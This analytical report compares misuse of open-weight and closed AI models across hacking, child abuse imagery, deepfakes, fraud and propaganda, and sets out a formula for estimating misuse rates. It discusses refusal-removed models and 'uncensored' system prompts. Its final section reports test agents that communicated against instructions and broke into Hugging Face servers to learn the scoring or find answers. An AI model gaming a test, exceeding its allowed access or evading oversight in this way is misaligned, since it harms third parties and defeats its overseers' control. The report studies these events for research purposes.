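In June 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined the website code and network records of four criminal storefronts, including Xanthorox and one called WormGPT. According to ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, the storefronts used services from legitimate companies. These included the closed-model developers Anthropic and xAI; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which have all published open weights; and OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Other companies provided web hosting or payment services.

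The list suggests that criminal sellers use both kinds of model, but it doesn't show how often they use each. A company's name in a website's code may mean that the seller sends every request to that company or has only set up a connection. A developer's name may not show which kind of model is in use, since Alibaba, for example, sells closed models and also publishes open-weight ones.

ThreatDown concludes that most criminal AI products are jailbroken wrappers, resold access to ordinary models, or scams that deliver nothing, and that models trained from scratch for crime are "vanishingly rare". BI.ZONE found that 70 per cent of uncensored products were retrained open-source models, which are much easier to make than models trained from scratch. The apparent conflict may also reflect different samples, since BI.ZONE included free products while ThreatDown mapped four storefronts. Open-weight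 models may well be more common among free products than paid ones.

Earlier reports linked a WormGPT product to GPT-J-6B, an old open-weight model, but the storefront that ThreatDown examined may use a different model. CrowdStrike found that two ransomware families shared encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT. The flaws are evidence that the ransomware's developers used a product with that name, but they don't show which model it ran on.

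BI.ZONE found subscriptions costing between $6 and $990 a month. ThreatDown thinks that a criminal choosing between a service at $50 a week and a free model that runs offline "has an easy decision". Yet people still sell subscriptions, presumably because some buyers lack the hardware or don't know about the free models. Quality may also matter, since BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and none could produce a working attack tool. The best scripts were well organised but had broken parts, and the worst didn't run at all. BI.ZONE published these results in June 2026, before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, so the results may understate what a criminal can now get from an open-weight model.

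*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes another market, in which unofficial resellers offer discounted access to leading closed models, including in countries where the developers don't sell it. Some customers are researchers who can't afford the official price or can't buy access where they live, so buying from these resellers is weak evidence of criminal intent. Some resellers also misrepresent which model they supply, like the group that Anthropic found selling fake access to Claude.

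Thieves also want access to closed models. CrowdStrike published login credentials for a decoy system and watched what intruders did with them. One intruder tried to use Anthropic's Claude 3 through a cloud provider's servers in seven regions. That is only one attempt, but the intruder evidently thought access to a closed model was worth stealing even though open-weight models were free to download.

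### Computers left open to the internet

Guerrero-Saade compared open-weight use to an iceberg because of a scan for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, only the computer running Ollama can use it, but an owner can open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS with Censys, reports finding 175,108 open hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The researchers saw 36 per cent of these hosts only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

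At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts (about 0.11 per cent) used standard "uncensored" prompts, which are standing instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could count only prompts that the hosts revealed. A Reuters story on the same research, republished by Carrier Management, reported that 7.5 per cent of visible system prompts could enable harmful activity.

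The two percentages have different denominators. The 0.11 per cent is a share of all hosts, including those whose prompts the researchers couldn't see. The 7.5 per cent is a share of the models with visible prompts, roughly a quarter of the models observed. If none of the hidden prompts were harmful, about 1.9 per cent of all observed models (0.25 × 0.075) would have harmful prompts. If hidden prompts were harmful as often as visible ones, the share would be 7.5 per cent. Neither figure converts directly into a share of hosts, because many hosts held several models.

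The two figures also measure different things. The 201 hosts used recognisable templates for turning off safeguards. The 7.5 per cent covered any prompt that the researchers thought could enable harm, including hacking, scams, hate speech and violent content. A prompt that instructed a model to write scam messages but contained no "uncensored" template would count only towards the second figure.

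The two published figures describe which models were running and how their owners had set them up. They don't measure misuse, because they don't show what people asked the models to do. An "uncensored" prompt might belong to a fraudster, a novelist or a security tester. Guerrero-Saade may have seen other evidence for his statement that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but these figures don't establish how much of it was.

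SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use exposed computers to write spam or phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts advertised models that could use tools, which could let an intruder run code or reach other systems. SentinelLABS describes these as risks and gives no count of actual cases.

The scan is also weak evidence about self-hosting as a whole. Careful criminals have good reason to keep a model private, which is Ollama's default setting. Many of the exposed hosts probably belong to hobbyists and companies that changed the setting without understanding the consequences. Suspicious prompts could therefore be more or less common on exposed hosts than on private ones.

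### Counting refusal-removed models

Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer in November 2026 that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 open-weight models with their refusals removed. ThreatDown found 6,644 that month, which is probably the same count. ThreatDown's count included models whose publishers described them as uncensored or something similar.

The number of such models has grown quickly. ThreatDown counted 75 released in July 2025, 822 in April 2026 and 611 in June. If ThreatDown could date only models that were still online, the growth may look steeper than it was, since older models have had more time to disappear. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports similar growth in models altered with one common method, from about 600 on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

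Academic and industry researchers have reached larger totals, partly by using broader definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, the pages where people publish model files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models. The security company 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards.

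| Source | Count runs to | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models that lack safeguards, including some released without them | 11,598 | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories of models that publishers had apparently altered | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered models, copies, mixtures and training datasets | 12,360 | Not given |
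| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models whose publishers labelled them as lacking safeguards | 6,644 | 22 million in 30 days |

The drop of almost half between the March and July 2026 totals probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted, rather than a fall in supply. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories, but only 3,471 are original altered models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and the remaining 725 are mixtures of models or training datasets. The copies make these models harder to remove, because deleting an original leaves its copies in place, but they don't give a criminal thousands of different capabilities.

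Lin and colleagues classed a model as uncensored if it lacked proper safeguards, even if nobody had removed any. Their most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French developer Mistral. The ten most downloaded models, several of them also ordinary releases, account for about 85 million of the roughly 179 million downloads in their total. A large part of the apparent demand for uncensored models is therefore demand for well-known models that people use for many purposes.

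In Sokhansanj's narrower count, the altered models had 43.1 million recorded downloads altogether, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ThreatDown later found 22 million downloads in 30 days. Demand may have grown a great deal, but the two studies covered different sets of models, and ThreatDown gives no figure for ordinary models over the same 30 days.

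As with gpt-oss, download counts don't show how many people use a model, and Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. This seemed to be rare for uncensored models in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. But 10a Labs later described a company that sold access to several, so some use of uncensored models now goes through a service that could keep logs.

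Hugging Face's figures also exclude copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33 per cent, on at least one of five other platforms.

A growing supply of altered models doesn't necessarily mean that more people use them. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month until a new tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. But the number of new applications built on such models had begun to rise sharply months earlier, when the models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that ease of use drives the growth in applications more than the number of models does. If that is right, the thousands of models on Hugging Face are a poor measure of how many people want one for crime.

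### What people use them for

Publishers of uncensored models mostly advertise them for general conversation and sexual or other adult fiction. Lin and colleagues sorted their 11,598 models by the uses the publishers listed, and some models had several. They found 5,056 for general uncensored content, 3,446 for adult role-play and 807 for unrestricted coding. Only 413, or 3.6 per cent, were listed for offensive security, which includes both criminal hacking and authorised testing of computer systems, but a criminal could just as well use a general model.

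Applications are somewhat better evidence of use, because a developer has built something with the model. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. The reviewers classed 14, about 6 per cent, as malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, though one imitated Hitler and produced racist text. The reviewers judged most of the others to be harmless tools for running a model locally.

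10a Labs reached a much higher figure, classing 411 of 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. Its definition included hacking, fraud and malware tools. It classed the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16 per cent of the applications processed documents. It used a language model to classify the applications in a single pass, and no person checked the results. The share of malicious applications may have risen since Lin and colleagues did their study, but the difference in method could explain much of the gap.

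Few of these applications seem to have attracted much attention. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. But some widely used criminal tools may be missing because their makers keep the code private.

Lin and colleagues also identified 52 websites that offered services built on uncensored models. Ten of them helped with hacking or writing malicious code. But about 71 per cent of the 52 also offered closed models or open-weight ones with their safeguards intact, so a crime committed through one of those sites might not involve an uncensored model. On three underground forums, the researchers found only 32 listings about the models they had identified. Most promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to a paid criminal service. The search would have missed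 private chats and posts that didn't name a model.

Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with security research and catching offenders. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann, whose tool removes refusals, compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. None of them estimated how much of the use is lawful.

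Evidence of harmful use is just as anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on Trump Tower. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no safeguards on altered open-weight models, so the claim is plausible, but people in such chat rooms may exaggerate. A user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and someone recommended Weidmann's tool. BI.ZONE would presumably have counted the question as interest in a guarded model, even if the user then switched to an altered one.

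## Sexual images, fraud and propaganda: does the pattern hold outside hacking?

Hackers mostly use AI models for text and code. People who make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, need image and video models, where the balance of misuse between open-weight and closed models is different. On the forums researchers have studied, offenders mostly use open-weight models. But in early 2026 Grok, xAI's closed service, produced far more sexualised images than anyone had recorded on those forums.

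Images are also better evidence than code. Hackers have no reason to show anyone the scripts a model wrote, but people post sexual images on forums and social media, where researchers can collect them. Detection software can sometimes match an image to the family of models that made it, and some files contain hidden data that identifies the model, if the offender hasn't removed it.

Image models small enough to run on a home computer can produce abusive sexual images, whereas the largest open-weight language models need expensive equipment. The cost of hardware probably keeps many hackers on hosted services, but it is a much smaller obstacle to making these images.

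### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF then found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

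These totals are an indirect measure of production because they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, so at least some of the rise in videos is probably real.

The IWF writes that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders because they run locally, accept any request and lack meaningful moderation. It gives no percentage, but its analysts have seen offenders on some dark web forums advise each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company could keep records and trace them. Some forums ban users who try such services.

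The IWF defines a cloud service by where the model runs, not by whether its weights are public, so the offenders' objection would apply equally to an open-weight model on a company's servers. They want to host the model themselves, and they need open weights to do that. This is much clearer evidence of self-hosted misuse than anything in the hacking cases. When investigators in those cases could establish how an attacker reached an open-weight model, they found a hosted service.

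Members of these forums care more than most people about staying anonymous, and less careful offenders may behave differently. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, and it warns that a single application can now do what used to take several tools and some expertise. But the IWF cannot see material on private devices and encrypted networks, where self-hosted models are probably more common than in the cases it finds.

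### Downloadable deepfake models and the images on one forum

Researchers have counted both the tools for making sexual images of adults and the results. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined altered versions of open-weight image models that anyone could download. It found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai, nearly all apparently meant to imitate a real person. People had downloaded these almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,100 deepfake models the study checked more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent targeted women.

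Not all of these models were meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw". The tags probably understate the sexual use, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues point out that download sites can't provide figures for the images people make with the models. Their study covered only downloadable models, so it could not have found misuse of closed ones.

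In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the images themselves, collecting 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people from one 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. About 56 per cent showed people who weren't celebrities, so counting AI models made to depict celebrities misses much of the abuse.

The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux. Among the videos, it attributed 66.5 per cent to Wan, from Alibaba, and 7.3 per cent to Hunyuan. All four are open-weight families, and together they account for about 13,900 of the 21,700 items the researchers tried to attribute. If the detector is right, open-weight models made at least 64 per cent of those items from the board.

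The detector may be wrong about some images. It ranks possible sources, and Cui and colleagues accepted the top-ranked one for each. They left out 2,363 partly altered photographs because detectors often mistake these for real pictures. Identifying the model family also doesn't show how someone accessed the model. Alibaba sells access to some versions of Wan as a service, so some of the "Wan" videos may have been made on a company's servers.

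The choice of forum matters more, because this board probably under-represents easy closed services. People post requests, and a small group with the necessary skills fulfils some of them; one person produced 780 items. Someone who can get the same image from a chatbot has no need to ask a stranger there. Cui and colleagues did see links on the board to Grok and Meta AI, and a few cases in which people had got around a general service's restrictions. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study that covers 4chan, found that three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools that would let people make images on their own. That fits a community that prefers not to depend on any provider, but we can't infer much from it about people outside that community.

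*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a few open-weight models have become the main tools for making sexual deepfake videos. Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos the researchers counted on Civitai. But that count compares open-weight models only with one another, and it covers sexual videos in general, which the researchers use as a stand-in for those made without consent.

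Kamachee and colleagues' history of image models is more useful for comparing open and closed models. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed service. It had filtered sexual material out of the training data, and it also filtered users' requests and the generated images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on poorly filtered data and came with a safety filter that users could switch off. Within months, communities dedicated to non-consensual sexual images formed around it.

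This contrast suggests that open release made a large difference, but the two models also differed in their training data and safeguards. Separating the effect of openness from that of weak safeguards would require comparing the open model with a popular closed service that was just as permissive.

### Grok's images in January 2026

Grok has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to sexualise pictures of women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

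The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many images were sexualised:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
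| Who had to appear | Women | Women, men or children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41 per cent | About 65 per cent |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in eleven days |

The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more people and more days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, scaled up to a total of 4.6 million. The group's definition included underwear and swimwear, so many of these images were much milder than the material on 4chan. Neither total establishes how many images showed a real person who had not consented.

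The estimate for children is less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in classifying the images would add to the uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the central estimate as a minimum, citing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. It also counts every sexualised image of a child as abuse material, although the campaign group did not apply the legal standards that the IWF uses.

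Even so, the scale was exceptional. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said earlier tools were harder to use, less widespread and not part of a large platform. Here, the service was built into a site that people already had open. Convenience may also explain why scammers stay with familiar chatbots.

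xAI could have read every one of these requests, so the ability to monitor a model does little good if the company lets it comply. But control of the service did allow a quick correction. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, and the following week it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Stability AI had no comparable way to change the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

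Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them under its own name. X's new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Only xAI can count those, and neither it nor X responded to the newspaper's questions.

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to SpaceDaily. Findings have come more slowly. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, published an update on its investigation in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom also warned X about hate and terrorist material at that time. In December, Vergnolle still described the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU could enforce its existing law. So far, the best figures come from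 journalists and a campaign group rather than from a regulator with access to xAI's records.

### Fraud and propaganda

Investigators can rarely identify the model behind a scam message or a propaganda post. Text copied from a chatbot has no file metadata or pixels to analyse. It is often short, and people edit and translate it. Models may also write alike because developers train them on each other's answers, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing with Claude.

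Even a very large fraud case can therefore provide no evidence about whether open-weight or closed models are misused more often. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered content to impersonate public figures. The Commission was investigating how Meta handled the advertisements, so it did not need to establish which models had been used to make them.

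Two cases in closed companies' reports name open-weight models. In one, criminals published fake computer-repair instructions through DeepSeek's hosted service and four closed chatbots. In the other, the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user brought documents to ChatGPT that named DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used those models. If a team had done all its writing on a local model, OpenAI would have had no activity to detect.

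In contrast to these two cases, OpenAI and Anthropic have traced many scams and influence operations on their own services. Closed models clearly account for more of the reported cases, but the two companies had access only to their own logs.

Fraudsters still have more reason to use closed models than people who make child abuse images do. A request for an abusive image reveals the crime, so a closed service has a good chance of blocking it, and the record could help convict the user. A request for a friendly message or a short post about electricity prices looks ordinary. A scammer whose requests go through has little reason to set up a model at home, although even an old open-weight model could write the same messages.

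### How the balance changes with the harm

| Harm | Reported cases | Volume | What nobody can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Closed models lead in company reports; outside investigators find both | Unknown | Code written with self-hosted models |
| Sexual images of children | Open-weight models lead, according to the IWF | Unsettled, because of Grok | Images on private devices and encrypted networks |
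| Sexual images of adults without consent | Open-weight models lead on the forum studied | Grok, a closed service, has the largest estimate | Images that nobody posts, including those from Grok's app |
| Fraud | Closed models lead | Very large, but rarely tied to a model | Which models wrote most of the messages |
| Propaganda | Closed models lead | Unknown; many of the known posts had few readers | Text from self-hosted models |

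The measures for images of children conflict. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images from Grok in eleven days is almost three times the number of AI-generated items the IWF assessed in all of 2025. But the IWF counted only material that met its criteria for realistic child sexual abuse, and it saw only part of what exists. Nobody has applied one definition to both sets, so it isn't clear which kind of model produced more of the illegal material.

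The unit of counting also matters for images of adults. If a total combined every harm and counted each image as a case, most of it would be Grok's output from a few days in January. Counting offenders could change the ranking, but the published estimates don't include how many people made Grok's millions of images, and 4chan's users are anonymous.

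## From reported cases to rates of misuse

Grok comes first in a count of sexualised images, but the count doesn't show whether Grok's users were more likely to ask for such images than people running Stable Diffusion at home. Comparing those rates also requires knowing how much people used each model and what share of the misuse became public. The published counts include neither figure, and these figures can affect the comparison more than the number of cases does.

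### The formula and an invented example

Let U be the amount that people use one kind of model in a year, measured in requests or some other unit, and let m be the number of misuse incidents per unit of use. The true number of incidents is U × m. Only some of these become public with a model's name attached. If v, the visibility, is the chance that any one incident does so, the number of reported cases, R, is:

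R = U × m × v

Visibility is itself the product of three chances:

v = (chance of detection) × (chance of naming the model) × (chance of publication)

Each chance applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose investigators detect half of all attacks of a certain kind, name the model in a tenth of those they detect, and publish half of the cases in which they name it. Then v is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, so one attack in 40 enters the record.

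Rearranging the first formula gives m = R / (U × v). Writing this once for open-weight models and once for closed ones, and dividing the first by the second, gives the comparison:

m(open)/m(closed) = [R(open)/R(closed)] × [U(closed)/U(open)] × [v(closed)/v(open)]

Published cases supply only the first bracket.

In a hypothetical year, there are 80 reported misuse cases for closed models and 20 for open-weight ones, and people use closed models four times as much. If both kinds of case are equally visible, the ratio of the open-weight misuse rate to the closed-model rate is 0.25 × 4 × 1 = 1, so the rates are the same even though closed models account for 80 per cent of the reports. If closed-model cases are five times as visible, the ratio is 5, which means people misuse open-weight models five times as often per unit of use. If closed-model cases are half as visible, the ratio is 0.5, which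 means people misuse open-weight models half as often.

The two rates are equal when the visibility ratio reaches a break-even point:

v(closed)/v(open) = [R(closed)/R(open)] × [U(open)/U(closed)]

In the example, the break-even point is 4 × 0.25, or 1, so if closed-model cases are at all more visible, the open-weight rate is higher. With equal use, the break-even point would be 4, and closed-model cases would have to be more than four times as visible for open-weight models to have the higher rate. Break-even points are useful because we can't determine the visibility ratio itself, but we may be able to tell whether it is above or below a given number. That may be possible when the break-even point is 0.1 or 50, but probably not when it is 1.5.

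Chance affects the result less than either correction does. If the 20 open-weight cases were independent of one another, the same underlying rate could easily produce anywhere from 11 to 29 cases in another year, which would change the result by less than half in either direction.

A bigger problem is that "open-weight" covers both hosted and self-hosted use, and self-hosted use is much less visible. If hardly any self-hosted cases come to light, nearly all the reported open-weight cases will be hosted ones. Dividing them by all open-weight use would then treat people who run models themselves as if they almost never misused them. It makes more sense to compare closed services with hosted open-weight services first, because both have logs and measurable use, and to leave self-hosting as a separate unknown.

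### How much people use each kind of model

The best public figures on use come from gateways, services that pass customers' requests to many developers' models. Gateways mostly count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Customers of OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, used 235 trillion tokens in the week to 6 December 2026, according to *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 央广网. The seven Chinese models in the top ten accounted for 57.6 per cent of the total, and the three American models for about 9 per cent.

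Counting requests instead of tokens gives a different result. Four American developers received 46.9 per cent of OpenRouter's text requests that week, and four Chinese developers received 43.9 per cent. The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same models, but much of the difference probably comes from long tasks. As 央广网 explains, a coding or agent task can use many tokens in a single request.

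A developer's nationality is also only a rough guide to openness, since Alibaba sells some closed models and OpenAI has published the open-weight gpt-oss. The venture capitalist Tunguz sorted OpenRouter's models by openness in a snapshot from earlier in 2026. Open-weight models accounted for 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classified, and closed models for 30.9 per cent.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also runs a gateway. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models processed 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens but accounted for just under 4 per cent of spending. Roughly one in eight enterprise customers used an open-weight model that month. The token and spending figures count only four developers that serve their own open-weight models on the gateway. The customer figure also includes models such as Qwen and gpt-oss, whichever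 company hosts them.

The shares also change quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* put the open-weight share at 36 per cent of tokens and nearly 9 per cent of spending in July. The token share reached 62 per cent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

The table below combines these real measures of use with the invented count of 80 closed-model cases and 20 open-weight ones. The third column applies if misuse is equally visible for both types of model.

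| Measure of use | Closed use for each unit of open-weight use | Open-weight misuse rate compared with closed | Break-even visibility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, June | About 24 | 6 times as high | 0.17 |
| Enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway, June | About 8, if every customer also uses a closed model | Twice as high | 0.5 |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, June | 2.4 | 0.6 times as high | 1.6 |
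| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, 22 August | 0.6 | 0.15 times as high | 6.5 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, Tunguz's snapshot | 0.45 | 0.11 times as high | 8.9 |

Depending on the measure, platform and date chosen, the same 100 cases can make open-weight models look six times as prone to misuse as closed ones, or about a ninth as prone.

The best unit for a misuse rate depends on the question. A rate per user is useful for estimating how many customers are criminals. The number of requests is closer to the number of chances a model has to help or refuse. A rate per token gives a lot of weight to long automated jobs, which makes some sense for hacking agents but very little for 50-word scam messages.

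Tokens also make comparisons over time misleading. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts OpenRouter's weekly total at 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025. OpenRouter's weekly requests rose from about 1.1 billion to 8.16 billion in a year. These figures imply that the average request grew from about 6,500 tokens to about 29,000. If criminals had behaved as before, cases per token would have fallen by three-quarters while cases per request stayed the same.

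Gateways cover only part of the market. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own premises. Huge numbers of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the developers' own apps, so gateways probably understate the closed share of hosted use. Tunguz also says open models still handle only a fraction of all AI processing. Counting self-hosted use would raise the open share of total use, but nobody knows by how much.

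Download counts can't fill this gap. People don't download closed models such as Claude, so a comparison by downloads would set closed use at zero. The number of available models is even less help because it measures supply. Hugging Face has more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, but many of them may have no regular users.

Computing power could in principle measure the use of closed, hosted and self-hosted models. But developers rarely publish how much computing each token takes, and a graphics card in someone's home may run video games instead of language models. Spending is a crude substitute because prices differ between models. Open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway cost about a tenth of the average, partly because some of the models are smaller and partly, no doubt, because their developers accept lower margins.

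The measure of use should also match the type of harm. On Vercel's gateway, OpenAI's and Google's closed models generated 92 per cent of the images in June. But when Cui and colleagues ran a detector on sexual images from 4chan, it attributed well over half of them to two open-weight model families. Business customers who pay for product pictures are a poor comparison group for anonymous forum users, and images generated on users' own computers never pass through the gateway. Still, the contrast suggests that image abuse should not be divided by a model's share of text tokens.

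### Why nobody has measured visibility

Measuring visibility directly would require knowing the true number of cases, including those nobody found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish twice and checking how many turn up both times. Researchers could apply the same method to two independent lists of attacks. Suppose a closed company lists 40 attacks that used its service, outside investigators find 20, and five appear on both lists. The company then caught a quarter of the attacks that outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all attacks, the true total is 40 × 20 / 5, or 160.

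The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. But companies exchange tips, and careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. Both would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The lists would also have to identify operations clearly enough to match them, and threat reports often avoid doing so. For self-hosted models, there is no company list.

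Providers could also measure detection by having authorised testers open accounts, imitate criminal projects and record how many the provider notices. This would work for DeepSeek's hosted service as well as for ChatGPT, and it would show whether companies with closed models detect more misuse. It would not measure how often companies publish what they find, and there is no equivalent test for models that people run on their own computers.

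Without such measurements, the most anyone can do is judge which way each kind of source leans:

| Source | Why its visibility is uneven | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|
| Closed companies' threat reports | The companies read logs from their own services | Strongly towards closed models |
| Leaked attack servers | Some coding tools store conversations on the attacker's machine | Towards tools that keep logs, such as Claude Code |
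| Malware that contacts a model | The program has to contain a way to reach the model | Towards hosted models, open-weight or closed |
| Criminal forums | People ask for help when a model refuses | Towards models with strong safeguards |
| Server scans and counts of altered models | Closed models don't appear in them at all | Entirely towards open-weight models |
| Images on specialist forums | People with a permissive chatbot don't need the forum | Probably towards open-weight models |
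| Images that Grok posted on X | The service published its own output | Entirely towards a closed model |

We can't assume that combining these sources would cancel out their biases, because nobody knows how large the biases are. The visibility ratio also varies with the kind of case. When code is written on a private computer, closed-model cases are probably many times as visible as open-weight ones. For hosted open-weight services, the difference may depend mainly on whether the host looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. A ransomware attack that shuts a hospital will be detected whatever model the attacker used, so open-weight and closed cases can differ much only in how likely the model is to be named.

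### Attacks that nobody ordered

Two sets of break-ins disclosed in July 2026 show unusually clearly how visible such incidents are, because the companies responsible later searched their own records and published dates. Both sets happened during tests, and no one had told the models to attack the victims.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. The agents were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research.

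Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scoring software to check their method as well as the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions.

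The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, carried out most of this activity. METR had unusually good evidence, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. However, it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it described those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's account.

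Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still could not identify the model. For five days, the case was public but could not be counted as misuse of either an open-weight or a closed model.

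OpenAI supplied the missing name on 21 July, one day after learning it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July and concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own network. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen signs of unapproved communication between agents, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was.

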